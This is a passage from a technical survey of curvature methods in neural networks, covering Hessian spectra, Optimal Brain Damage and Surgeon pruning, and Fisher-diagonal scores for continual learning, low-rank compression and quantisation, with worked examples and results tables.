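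A layer's block is enough to predict the effect of changing that layer alone, but treating the blocks together as the whole Hessian leaves out the interactions between layers. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with each weight as its own layer, this means replacing the off-diagonal 1s with zeros. The curvature is then 1 in every direction, whereas the true eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The flat direction is lost because it depends on a change in one layer compensating for a change in the other.

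In tests on real models, Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian by a random vector spanning all layers, then compared each layer's part of the result with the product from that layer's own block. For a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion weights, the average error was 94% of the length of the correct answer. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.31.

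The size of this error depends heavily on the number of layers. If all entries of the Hessian had similar sizes and random signs, the test would give an error of 98%, because the terms linking each layer to the other 26 would far outnumber the terms within it. So the result shows that cross-layer terms add up when every layer changes at once, but not that any two layers are strongly coupled. On a 1.3-billion-weight model fine-tuned to write code, the error was 121% and the cosine similarity was 0.004. Numerical noise could also push the similarity towards zero, so computing the same product twice would be a useful control.

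### Too few inputs create false flat directions

With N inputs and C outputs, the limit described earlier allows at most NC nonzero eigenvalues. For a classifier's Fisher information, the limit drops to N(C − 1) because raising all logits equally adds no curvature.

*ViViT* (Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig, 2021) uses an image classifier with 895,210 weights and ten classes. With a batch of 128 images, the Fisher information has at most 128 × 9 = 1,152 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 894,058 directions, or about 99.9%, are flat. This would be true of any ten-class network of this size on this batch. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 allow at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, which leaves at least 445,210 flat directions. At least 99,468 images would be needed for the limit to reach the number of weights.

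Drawing one label per input, instead of averaging over all classes, lowers the matrix's maximum rank to N, the number of inputs. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, give the general bound and call the matrix "severely underdetermined" for networks with millions of weights. Language models have a higher limit because each predicted token counts as an input. But with one sampled label per token, 10 million tokens still give at most 10 million nonzero eigenvalues for a model with 168 million weights. The bound doesn't apply to the full Hessian, whose residual term can increase the rank.

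The same limit makes exact calculation possible on small batches. The Gauss-Newton matrix can be written as VVᵀ, where V has one column for each pair of input and class. The smaller matrix VᵀV has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and multiplying its corresponding eigenvectors by V gives the eigenvectors of the full matrix, apart from their length. For 128 images, this replaces a matrix of 895,210 rows with one of 1,280. Computing V takes about as much computation as ten gradients, one per class. Matveev and colleagues combined this method with Lanczos iteration to extract 12,000 eigenvectors from each of their digit classifiers, which took about 150 GPU-hours in total.

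Small samples also distort the steep directions. Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig compared the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors on a batch with the corresponding space on all the training data. The overlap fell as batches shrank and, for a fixed batch size, as training went on. Using too few samples can also produce spurious negative curvature. In a 12-billion-weight model, Granziol found negative eigenvalues that disappeared once he used more of the model's training text. On Wikipedia text, they shrank but remained.

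The amount of data needed varies. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, while *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training compressed language models, uses 200,000 tokens for its spectra.

### Small and nearly equal eigenvalues

According to a rule of thumb from Meterez and colleagues, Lanczos iteration resolves eigenvalues larger than about λ₁/m² after m steps, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. This limit is about 1.4 million times smaller than λ₁ after 1,200 steps, but only 100 times smaller after ten. The method can't distinguish eigenvalues below the limit from one another. Resolution is worse for the Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix, because the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues as well as large positive ones.

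Rounding error also limits how small an eigenvalue can be measured. Granziol ran ten steps on a 70-billion-weight model with two text datasets. Nearly all the eigenvalues clustered at a single value, 0.0145 on one dataset and 0.000001 on the other. He notes that the smaller value is still about ten times the relative precision of the arithmetic, and leaves open whether the directions are truly flat or only nearly so. However, rounding errors scale with the largest eigenvalue, which was about 82,000 in absolute value on the first dataset. Multiplying this by the relative precision of 0.00000012 gives an error of about 0.01, which is too large to distinguish either cluster from zero.

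Another problem is that eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are not individually meaningful. For example, the eigenvectors of a two-by-two matrix with 1.01 and 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere are the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates the eigenvectors by 32 degrees, although they still span the same plane. When eigenvalues are close together, a slightly different sample of text can therefore produce very different eigenvectors. It is safer to interpret the space spanned by a group of eigenvectors, and to end the group at a clear gap between eigenvalues. Matveev and colleagues note that the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors is unique only if eigenvalue k is strictly larger than eigenvalue k + 1.

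### How large the models have been

Granziol and Juarev analysed OpenAI's open-weight model of 120 billion weights, which appears to be the largest model with a Hessian spectrum published in 2025 or 2026.

| Study | Weights | Lanczos steps | Smallest eigenvalue resolved, by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 of the largest |
| Granziol | 70 billion | 10 | 1/100 of the largest |
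| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 of the largest |

The two large runs give some information about the steepest directions and almost none about the flat ones. Granziol and Juarev used sequences of only 64 tokens and lacked the resources to vary the amount of data, and they call their plot only indicative. Granziol did not repeat his runs with different random vectors. Meterez and colleagues also tested their method on artificial matrices with known eigenvalues, and recovered them accurately far into the tail.

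### Checks before interpreting a direction

1. **Convergence.** For each approximate eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, compute Hv − λv, which takes one more product. Its length should be small compared with the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalues. Then double the number of Lanczos steps and discard any eigenvalue that moves noticeably.
2. **Number of samples.** Work out how many flat directions the inputs and outputs force, and report this next to the number observed. Doubling the inputs should leave the genuine flat directions flat.
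3. **A second data split.** Measure the curvature along the same directions on new inputs. The top eigenvalues from the first split are biased upwards, because their eigenvectors are the steepest directions for those particular inputs. Falsely flat directions will often turn out to be curved. The choice of inputs matters as well as their number: Bernstein and colleagues got different top eigenvectors when they left out the images that their network had learned with wrong labels.

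## Scoring single weights: Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

One of the older uses of curvature in neural networks is to score each weight by how much the loss would rise without it. Engineers wanted these scores for pruning, which makes a network smaller by setting its least important weights to zero. The scores are also useful to interpretability researchers, who delete parts of networks to find out what those parts do.

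### Optimal Brain Damage

The saliency of a weight is the increase in loss from deleting it. Measuring it directly means deleting each weight in turn and running all the data through the network again. Le Cun and colleagues instead predicted it from the quadratic approximation, ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, using three assumptions:

1. Training has reached a minimum, so the gradient term is zero.
2. The loss is nearly quadratic, so third and higher derivatives don't matter.
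3. Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so only the diagonal entries of H matter.

Deleting weight q changes it by −w_q, which gives the saliency

s_q = ½H_qq w_q².

The third assumption matters only when several weights are deleted at once, because each off-diagonal entry multiplies the changes in two different weights. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, is the special case where every weight has the same curvature, since saliency then depends only on a weight's size.

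Le Cun and colleagues computed the Hessian's diagonal entries with a backward pass for second derivatives, which takes about as much computation as the gradient. This pass is fast because it ignores interactions between units in the same layer, so its results are approximate. They then deleted some low-saliency weights, retrained the network and repeated the process.

Le Cun and colleagues tested Optimal Brain Damage on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 free weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error far less than deleting them in order of size. The predicted error matched the real error for the first 800 deletions or so, about 30% of the weights, and then increasingly underestimated it. They attributed this to the neglected off-diagonal terms and, as the deleted weights got larger, the neglected higher derivatives. With retraining, they could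 delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in error on the training or test set.

Optimal Brain Damage also describes using saliencies to study a network by hand. The researchers plotted the saliencies of an earlier digit network with 10,000 weights and were surprised to find that it could do without several large groups of them. They then removed its whole second-to-last layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before, so whether the deletion hurt performance depended on the measure used.

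### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork reported that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had investigated. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the off-diagonal entries and uses them to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion.

To delete weight q, they look for the change δ that minimises ½δᵀHδ while bringing weight q to exactly zero. Let e_q be the vector with a one in position q and zeros elsewhere. The constraint is then e_qᵀδ = −w_q, and adding it with a multiplier μ gives

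½δᵀHδ + μ(e_qᵀδ + w_q).

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives Hδ = −μe_q, so δ = −μH⁻¹e_q. Putting this into the constraint gives μ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian for weight q. The best change and its cost are therefore

δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q,

cost = w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq).

The eigenvectors of the Hessian show how this differs from Optimal Brain Damage. Let pᵢ be the squared component of e_q along eigenvector i, so that the pᵢ add up to one. Then

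H_qq = Σ pᵢλᵢ,

1/[H⁻¹]_qq = 1/Σ(pᵢ/λᵢ).

Optimal Brain Damage therefore uses the ordinary weighted average of the eigenvalues, which depends mostly on the largest. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses their harmonic average, which a single small eigenvalue can bring close to zero. If a direction is exactly flat and involves weight q, the predicted increase in loss is zero, because moving the weights along that direction can bring weight q to zero without changing the predicted loss.

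This means Optimal Brain Surgeon can fail when a direction is flat at the trained weights but not further out. In the two-weight network with output uv and target 1, the flat direction at (1, 1) is (1, −1)/√2. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes u by moving along this direction to (0, 2). It predicts no increase in loss, but the output there is 0 and the loss rises from 0 to ½. Optimal Brain Damage predicts an increase of ½ for deleting u, which happens to be correct.

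H also has no inverse when a direction is exactly flat, so Hassibi and Stork add a constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ to its diagonal. As a side effect, this discourages very large steps. In the two-weight network, the constant is far too small to help, because it raises the predicted increase in error only from zero to about the value of the constant.

Optimal Brain Surgeon also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, leaving out the residual term even when the network's errors are not small. The paper argues that keeping this term would make the pruned network relearn the noise in its training data. It suggests imagining new targets that would keep the network near its current minimum, which is close to the idea behind the behavioural loss.

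### A case where the two methods disagree

Consider a neuron that multiplies three inputs by weights of 1, 1 and 1.2 and adds up the results. Inputs 1 and 2 are nearly copies of each other, and input 3 is unrelated to them. If the loss is half the squared change in the neuron's output, each entry of the Hessian is the average product of two inputs:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
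| **Weight 1** | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| **Weight 2** | 1.9 | 2 | 0 |
| **Weight 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Optimal Brain Damage gives weights 1 and 2 a saliency of ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 each, and weight 3 a saliency of ½ × 1 × 1.2² = 0.72. It deletes weight 3, although that is the largest weight.

For Optimal Brain Surgeon, the Hessian block for weights 1 and 2 has determinant 4 − 3.61 = 0.39, so its inverse has diagonal entries 2/0.39 ≈ 5.13 and off-diagonal entries −1.9/0.39 ≈ −4.87. Deleting weight 1 raises the loss by 1/(2 × 5.13) ≈ 0.10 and increases weight 2 by 4.87/5.13 ≈ 0.95. Weight 2 is then 1.95, which reproduces nearly all of the two weights' original combined effect. No other weight can compensate for deleting weight 3, so deleting it still raises the loss by 0.72. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore deletes either weight 1 or weight 2, which are tied.

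The table gives the predicted increase in loss for several deletions.

| Deleted | Sum of saliencies | Real cost, other weights fixed | Real cost, other weights adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Weight 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Weights 1 and 3 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 0.82 |
| Weights 1 and 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Deleting either weight 1 or weight 2, with compensation, raises the loss only a little, but deleting both raises it more than any other deletion in the table. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one weight at a time and recalculates, which avoids this. After weight 1 is deleted and weight 2 has grown to 1.95, deleting weight 2 would raise the loss by another 3.80, so the method deletes weight 3 next.

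### The original experiments

Hassibi and Stork first compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their network had two hidden units and nine weights, and had learned the task perfectly. Each method deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve XOR, and further training could not repair the other two. When they trained the network from other starting points, Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose a correct weight to delete, and the other two methods sometimes did.

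The MONK's problems are three small benchmarks in which a network has to learn logical rules from examples. Optimal Brain Surgeon pruned networks already trained on them with weight decay, and accuracy did not change on the training or test data.

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Removed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 76% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 62% | 100% |
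| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 90% | 97.2% |

The largest experiment was on NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. Hassibi and Stork pruned a network of 5,546 weights to 1,560, a 72% reduction, and the error on test data fell by about 11%. The abstract compares the pruned network with the original NETtalk, which had 18,000 weights, and this makes the reduction look like 91%.

The MONK's and NETtalk results show that Optimal Brain Surgeon can remove many weights, but neither includes a comparison with Optimal Brain Damage. Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, compared the two methods on noisy classification problems and found that theirs did better on unseen data. They suggested that retraining in Optimal Brain Damage may do harm by fitting noise again.

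### Pruning layer by layer

The original Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse of the full Hessian, which makes it impractical for large networks. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) replaces the whole network's loss with a separate error for each layer, the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after pruning.

This makes the mathematics much easier. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, and each row of that matrix produces one output. If a row changes by δ, its output changes by δᵀx, and half the average squared change is

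½δᵀCδ, where C = average of xxᵀ.

C is usually called the input covariance, although the inputs' means are not subtracted. It is the Hessian of the layer-wise error for every row of the weight matrix, and computing it takes only forward passes. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for it, however large the deleted weight. The remaining approximation is using the layer's output error in place of the whole network's loss.

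*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made this fast enough for models with more than 100 billion weights. Each row loses different weights, and the calculation after each deletion needs the inverse of the Hessian for the remaining weights, so each row would need its own series of inverses. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the columns from left to right and compensating for each deletion only with weights further to the right, which lets all rows share one series of inverses. This reduces the computation by a factor roughly equal to the width of the layer, which is in the thousands for large models, but leaves fewer weights available to compensate. *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes to get more accurate results.

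Frantar and Alistarh set half the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, to zero in about four hours on one GPU. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token (lower is better). Perplexity fell slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, whereas magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000. The damage was greater in smaller models. Removing half the weights of a model with 125 million weights raised its perplexity from 27.7 to 36.9.

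A layer-wise score is of limited use for interpretation because it counts every change in a layer's output equally, including changes that later layers filter out. A weight can therefore have a high score without much effect on the model's predictions.

### Kronecker factors in The LLM Surgeon

van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, brought the model's loss back into the calculation. For each layer they compute C and a second matrix, G, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. They then approximate the curvature between the weight in row r, column c and the weight in row s, column d by G_rs × C_cd. This is the K-FAC approximation. If G is replaced by the identity matrix, which treats all outputs as equally important and independent, the result is the Hessian that SparseGPT uses.

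The inverse is just as simple, so the cost of deleting the weight w in row r and column c is

w²/(2[G⁻¹]_rr[C⁻¹]_cc).

The same algebra estimates how much the loss increases when a whole row or column is deleted, and gives an update to the remaining weights that compensates for many deletions together. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues estimate the curvature with the empirical Fisher. They prune in up to 40 rounds and recompute the curvature after each one, because the approximation of the loss becomes unreliable when the weights change a lot.

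Their experiments with whole rows and columns allow a fairly direct comparison between scoring without compensation, as in Optimal Brain Damage, and scoring with it, as in Optimal Brain Surgeon. The table gives perplexities for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which had a perplexity of 5.12 before pruning.

| Weights kept | Input covariance, no compensation | Kronecker factors, no compensation | Kronecker factors, full compensation |
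|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14,259 | 5.48 | 5.25 |
| 80% | 15,630 | 9.14 | 6.18 |
| 70% | 21,386 | 15.43 | 7.83 |

Pruning produced a working model only when it used information about which outputs matter. Compensation helped more as more weights were removed, but with light pruning it sometimes didn't help. In a 6.7-billion-weight OPT model, keeping 90% of the weights gave a perplexity of 10.53 without compensation and 10.77 with it.

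Kronecker factors had a smaller advantage over SparseGPT for pruning individual weights. With half of Llama 2's weights removed, perplexity was 6.08 with Kronecker factors and 6.51 with SparseGPT. Some of that gap may come from pruning in several rounds, since SparseGPT pruned in only one.

### Second-order pruning in 2025 and 2026

Layer-wise methods stalled at 50–60% sparsity. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, attribute this to minimizing the error of each layer separately. Small errors accumulate from one layer to the next, and each layer has to reproduce its old outputs even if a sparse model would work better with different ones. Lee and colleagues instead trained the model on its real loss while gradually forcing most weights to zero, using a diagonal curvature estimate to choose which ones. At 90% sparsity, their method gave the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 a perplexity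 of 27, compared with 1,430 for SparseGPT.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, did better by returning to the 1989 recipe. They score weights by ½H_qq w_q², delete them gradually and keep training. As a stand-in for H_qq they use the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores, so the scores need no extra gradient computation. Their results for the same model at 90% sparsity separate the contributions of score, schedule and training:

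| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.47 |
| SparseGPT, no further training | 1,514 |
| Second-order score, all at once, then training | 14.11 |
| SparseGPT, then training | 13.41 |
| Magnitude, all at once, then training | 13.18 |
| Second-order score, gradually during training | 11.60 |

Most of the recovery comes from training. The second-order score did worse than magnitude when 90% of the weights were pruned in one step, which fits the general finding that such scores become unreliable for large changes. The score does help when pruning is gradual. On a model with 125 million weights at 90% sparsity, it gave a perplexity of 43.8, compared with 47.6 for the best version of magnitude pruning and 54.3 for a score based on gradients alone.

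Jang and colleagues reached a perplexity of 19.67 with 99% of the weights removed. They report that mathematical reasoning and open-ended question answering deteriorate at such high sparsity, and that their sparse models only narrowly beat dense models of comparable size. The surviving weights also changed during training on 524 million tokens, so the results show how small a working model can be but give little evidence of how the original model worked.

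For pruning without retraining, neither the layer-wise error nor a quadratic approximation of the training loss is consistently the better objective. *MOONSHOT* (Afriat, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested both with several pruning algorithms. One of them, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, and does not adjust the remaining weights to compensate for pruning. Within a row, it therefore ranks weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage would under the layer-wise error. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights at 50% sparsity, SparseGPT had lower perplexity with the layer-wise error (27.2 against 29.1), while Wanda had lower perplexity with the training loss approximation (30.5 against 35.7). Combining the two objectives improved both algorithms.

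Adjusting the remaining weights more accurately brings only modest gains. SparseGPT approximates the best adjustment, while *OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) computes it almost exactly after another method has chosen the weights to delete. *OPTIMA* improved average accuracy in 40 of 49 settings. The mean gain was 0.61 percentage points at 50% sparsity and 1.01 at 60%. Accuracy fell in some settings, and Mozaffari and colleagues note that minimising a layer's output error does not guarantee better performance on tasks.

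*OBS-Diff* (2025) applies the 1992 formulas to diffusion models, which generate images. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) applies them to recurrent networks, using the covariance of the recurrent inputs as the Hessian.

### What a saliency means for interpretation

The Optimal Brain Damage saliency predicts how the loss changes when one weight is deleted and all the others stay fixed. An ablation measures the same change, so the two can be compared directly if the deletion is small enough for the approximation to hold. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) points out that deletions are often too large for this.

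Optimal Brain Surgeon scores each weight by predicting how much the loss will rise if that weight is deleted and the others are adjusted to compensate. A low score means that a similar network could work without the weight, but the present network may still depend on it. In the three-weight example, deleting weight 1 on its own raises the loss more than deleting weight 3. Weight 1 gets the lowest score only because adjusting weight 2 can compensate for its removal.

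Compensation also changes the network being studied. After pruning, weight 2 alone produces the contribution that weights 1 and 2 split evenly in the original neuron. Hassibi and Stork suggested that their pruned MONK's networks were simple enough to recover the logical rules behind the data. This could be a good way to learn about the task, but showing that the original network used the same rules would require testing them on the original weights.

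Redundant weights are a problem for both scores. In the earlier example, where the output is u + v capped at 1 and both weights equal 1, each weight has a saliency of zero. Adding the off-diagonal terms does not help, because the sum is well above the cap and so every second derivative is zero. The quadratic approximation therefore wrongly predicts that even deleting both weights would not increase the loss.

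Where the quadratic approximation does hold, the cost of deleting a group of weights is

½ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢHᵢⱼwⱼ,

with both sums running over the deleted weights. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, use this formula to search for weights whose effects cancel. Changing the sign of the 1.9 in the three-weight example gives such a pair. Deleting either weight alone would still cost 1, but deleting both would cost only 0.1. Weights 1 and 2 then look like the two most important weights in the neuron, although together they contribute almost nothing.

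Checking every group of weights is impossible, so Yu and colleagues start with one set of deletions and repeatedly swap weights in and out of it. They conjecture that magnitude pruning has remained competitive because more sophisticated methods score each weight by the effect of removing only that weight.

These problems arise because the important quantity often isn't a single weight. In the original three-weight example, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 3.9 for changing weights 1 and 2 together and 0.1 for raising one while lowering the other. The neuron depends on the sum of the two weights and hardly at all on their difference. The constraint in Optimal Brain Surgeon can apply to a direction just as well as to a weight. Removing the weights' component along a unit vector d costs

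½(d·w)² dᵀHd without compensation,

(d·w)²/(2dᵀH⁻¹d) with compensation.

*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) uses this kind of compensation when it removes singular components of a weight matrix, which are patterns spread over many weights. If d is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, both formulas give ½λ(d·w)², because adjusting the weights along the other eigenvectors cannot reduce the increase in loss. Matveev and colleagues used this score, without the factor of ½, to roughly halve the number of directions their student networks needed.

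## Importance scores from the Fisher diagonal

Eigenvectors are expensive to compute for a large network, so many practical methods still keep one number per weight. The cheapest such curvature score is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For weight i it is

F_i = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x) (∂ log p(y|x)/∂w_i)²,

the average squared gradient, with each label y weighted by the model's own probability for it. If the weights change by δ, and we ignore the off-diagonal entries, the model's predictions shift by a KL divergence of about

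½ΣF_iδ_i².

In the three main uses of the diagonal, researchers apply this formula to different changes in the weights: their movement during later training, the error from replacing a weight matrix with a simpler one, and the error from rounding. They also use the diagonal to compare the weights that different tasks rely on, and to merge models.

### Computing the diagonal

The exact sum takes one backward pass per label for every input, which is feasible with ten classes but not with a language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Drawing one label from the model for each input reduces this to one backward pass per input. The resulting squared gradient contains no terms from other weights, unlike the random estimate of a Hessian's diagonal, but it still varies with the label drawn. Soen and Sun (2024) warn against neglecting this variance in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher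 Information Matrix Estimators*. In the earlier example of a two-class model that gives one class a probability of 0.9, the squared gradient averages 0.09 but has a standard deviation of 0.24. An average over 100 such inputs is typically off by about 27%.

Each example's gradient also has to be squared before the gradients are summed. Gradients of 1 and −1 have an average square of 1, but their sum is 0. Van de Ven points out that PyTorch normally returns only the summed gradient for a batch, so these methods have to process examples one at a time. In his CIFAR-10 experiment, computing the exact diagonal added 55% to the total training time, and using one sampled label per input added 30%. Computing the exact diagonal on only 500 inputs added about 7%.

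### Protecting the weights that an old task needs

A network that learns one task and then another often loses the first skill, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

½λΣF_i(θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after training on the old task, and F_i is computed from the old task's data. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts.

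The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with a stiffness of λF_i. Suppose the new task alone would move a weight by a distance d, and its loss has curvature c along that weight. Minimising ½c(x − d)² + ½λF_ix² gives a movement of

x = cd/(c + λF_i).

If λF_i is nine times c, the weight moves only a tenth of the way. If F_i is zero, it moves the full distance.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. The old data affect the final probability of a set of weights only through p(θ | old data), so a learner that kept this distribution could discard the data. The true distribution is too complicated to store, so they approximate it with a normal distribution centred on θ*, in which each weight varies independently and has a precision (one over its variance) proportional to F_i. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this normal distribution, apart from a constant.

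They tested the method on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed random order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the new task properly, whereas the Fisher-weighted penalty let it learn the new task and remember the old ones. In van de Ven's digit experiment, networks reached about 99% accuracy with the penalty and 85.4% without it.

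Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence, capping the score for each game at 1, the human level. The total score stayed below 1 without the penalty. Agents trained with it learned several games but scored lower than ten networks trained separately.

### Ranking the parts of a weight matrix by effect

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece combines a pattern over inputs with a pattern over outputs, and its singular value is its size. If only the r largest pieces are kept, two thin matrices can replace the original. The result has the smallest squared error of any rank-r matrix, but minimizing squared error is the right goal only if all weights matter equally.

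Suppose a layer has a weight of 3 from its first input to its first output, a weight of 1 from its second input to its second output, and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so plain SVD truncated to rank 1 drops the smaller weight. If the Fisher scores of the two weights are 1 and 25, dropping the larger weight raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5, while dropping the smaller one raises it by ½ × 25 × 1² = 12.5. Multiplying each weight by the square root of its score before the decomposition changes the singular values to 3 and 5, so the truncation drops the larger weight instead.

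In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022), Hsu, Hua and colleagues found this problem in BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, after training it to rate how similar two sentences are. They sorted each layer's singular values into ten groups by size and deleted one group at a time from all layers.

| Group deleted | Drop in score, plain SVD | Drop in score, Fisher-weighted SVD |
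|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Ninth | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Smallest tenth | 4.9% | 0.2% |

Under plain SVD, the smallest pieces mattered more than the third-largest group, although compression deletes them first. Fisher weighting removed this anomaly.

The best factorisation has no closed formula when every weight has its own score, so *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) searches for it numerically. Hsu and colleagues instead gave all weights attached to the same input one shared score, the sum of their individual scores, so that ordinary SVD could solve the problem. When they kept a third of the ranks in BERT's transformer layers, its average score on seven language tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9 with plain SVD and to 59.4 with Fisher weighting. Further training raised the averages to 80.1 and 82.2, so the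 weighting mattered much less after training.

### Choosing how to round weights

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Three bits allow only eight values, so each weight w_i is rounded to the nearest one, Q(w_i). The predicted increase in loss is ½ΣF_i(w_i − Q(w_i))².

In *SqueezeLLM*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023) choose the eight values separately for each output of a layer, using a clustering method that minimises this sum. Each value is the average of the weights assigned to it, weighted by their Fisher scores. For example, if weights of 1 and 2 have scores of 9 and 1 and must share a value, the best choice is 1.1, which gives a sum of 0.45. The plain average of 1.5 would give 1.25.

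On a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, three-bit quantisation by this method gave a perplexity of 7.75, compared with 7.08 at full precision and 28.26 for rounding to evenly spaced values. The method differs from rounding in both the spacing of the values and the weighting, so the Fisher scores account for only part of the improvement.

A more recent experiment better isolates the contribution of Fisher scores. In *ActQuant*, Akbari, Akbari and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions to about 2.6 bits per weight, choosing the scale of each small block of weights to minimise a weighted rounding error. Weighting by size alone gave a 57.7% success rate on simulated tasks. Adding Fisher scores, computed from the loss on the robot's actions, raised it to 88.4% without changing memory use. The full-precision model reached 96.9%.

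Fisher scores can also guide how many bits each layer gets. *FAMPWQ* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quantises one layer at a time and scores it by the relative change in its Fisher diagonal. On two 7-billion-weight models, these scores correlated at 0.91 and 0.88 with the measured rise in perplexity from quantising each layer. At an average of 3.5 bits per weight, allocating bits by this score raised perplexity by 0.42, compared with 0.85 for allocation by weight size and 1.19 for random allocation.

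These correlations are high, but sensitivity varied between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few extreme layers could account for much of the agreement. The score also measures how much the diagonal changes, rather than its value at the original weights. The score's success supports using Fisher information to allocate bits but doesn't directly test the quadratic formula.

### Directions that the diagonal cannot show

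The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights, just as the layer-by-layer approximation leaves out interactions between layers. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), it gets the curvature of both eigenvectors wrong:

| Direction | True curvature | Curvature from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | 1 | 1 |
| v alone | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 1 |

The steep direction looks half as steep as it is, and the flat direction disappears from view.

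The error can grow with the number of weights. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs that are always equal to each other, and the curvature for each weight is 1. The curvature is 1,000 along the direction that changes all the weights equally, and zero along the 999 directions perpendicular to it. The diagonal assigns a curvature of 1 to every direction, so a search for low-scoring weights would find none of the flat directions.

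These errors depend on the coordinates. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) uses the general rule that the Fisher information in new coordinates is JᵀFJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to those coordinates. For the two-weight network, taking (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 as coordinates gives a matrix with 2 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal approximation is then exact, but choosing these coordinates requires knowing the eigenvectors of F.

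### Independent errors and coordinated changes

The diagonal works well for some purposes despite this blindness because many weight changes are not coordinated. If the changes average zero and are uncorrelated, the terms for pairs of weights in ½δᵀFδ average zero too, whatever the off-diagonal entries are. The expected cost is then exactly

½ΣF_i × average of δ_i².

In the two-weight network, independent errors of ±0.1 increase the loss by 0.02 when they have the same sign and leave it unchanged when they have opposite signs. The diagonal correctly predicts the average increase of 0.01.

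Simple rounding errors are often nearly uncorrelated across weights, which helps explain why the diagonal is useful for quantisation. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) covers the case where the curvature matrix itself is diagonal, so correlations between the errors make no difference. Methods that deliberately adjust one weight to cancel another's rounding error need the off-diagonal entries.

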